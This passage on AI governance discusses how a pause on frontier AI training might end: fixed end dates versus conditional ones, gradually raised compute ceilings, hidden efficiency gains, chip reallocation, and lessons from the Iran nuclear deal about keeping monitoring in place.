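A fixed end date is easy to understand, and it forces governments to reconsider a policy that might otherwise last out of habit. But it ignores whether AI has become safer, and it gives countries more reason to cheat as the date approaches. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would instead continue a halt until researchers had justified confidence that progress could resume without a catastrophe. They think this could take decades.

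A long wait can make a freeze harder to end. One contributor to the 2023 debate argued that if people could see a large jump coming, they might extend the pause repeatedly, increasing the overhang. Bostrom describes an extreme case where a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run superintelligence, and governments can no longer control it. He finds that under many assumptions it would be better to develop advanced AI quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. His calculation considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay.

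Stein-Perlman prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests for large training runs, to a ceiling that suddenly disappears. If governments raised the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP over four years, the largest run could grow only about 3.2x a year.

That would not be enough if people had improved their methods in secret. If methods became 243 times more efficient, a run at the old limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP had before. To cancel this jump, governments would first have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week. They would therefore need to learn about hidden methods before raising the limit. They could offer an amnesty to people who disclosed them, then test what the methods could do in small, supervised runs.

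Governments that want only a short pause also have to plan for the chips that training would have used. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, begins its proposals for the United States with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their computing to run existing models. This is simple to start, but companies could switch the chips back to training within days of the pause ending. Governments could prevent that by limiting how much computing each company may move back to training each month.

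The collapse of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that a freeze is easier to reverse when equipment is stored rather than destroyed. Under the deal, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage and continued limited research on better ones. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By 2023, US officials estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days, compared with about a year under the deal. Iran could not simply restart its reactor at Arak, however, because it had removed the core and filled it with concrete.

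Iran also reduced inspectors' access in 2021, so other countries knew less about its programme just as it was growing faster. An AI agreement could try to prevent this by putting chip records and inspections in a separate treaty that continued after the limits ended. Barnett and Scher want countries to build such monitoring before they agree to any halt, as part of an "off switch" for AI. If governments kept the monitoring running after a halt ended, they could see who was starting large training runs and might be able to stop them again. A country determined to race could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn the others.
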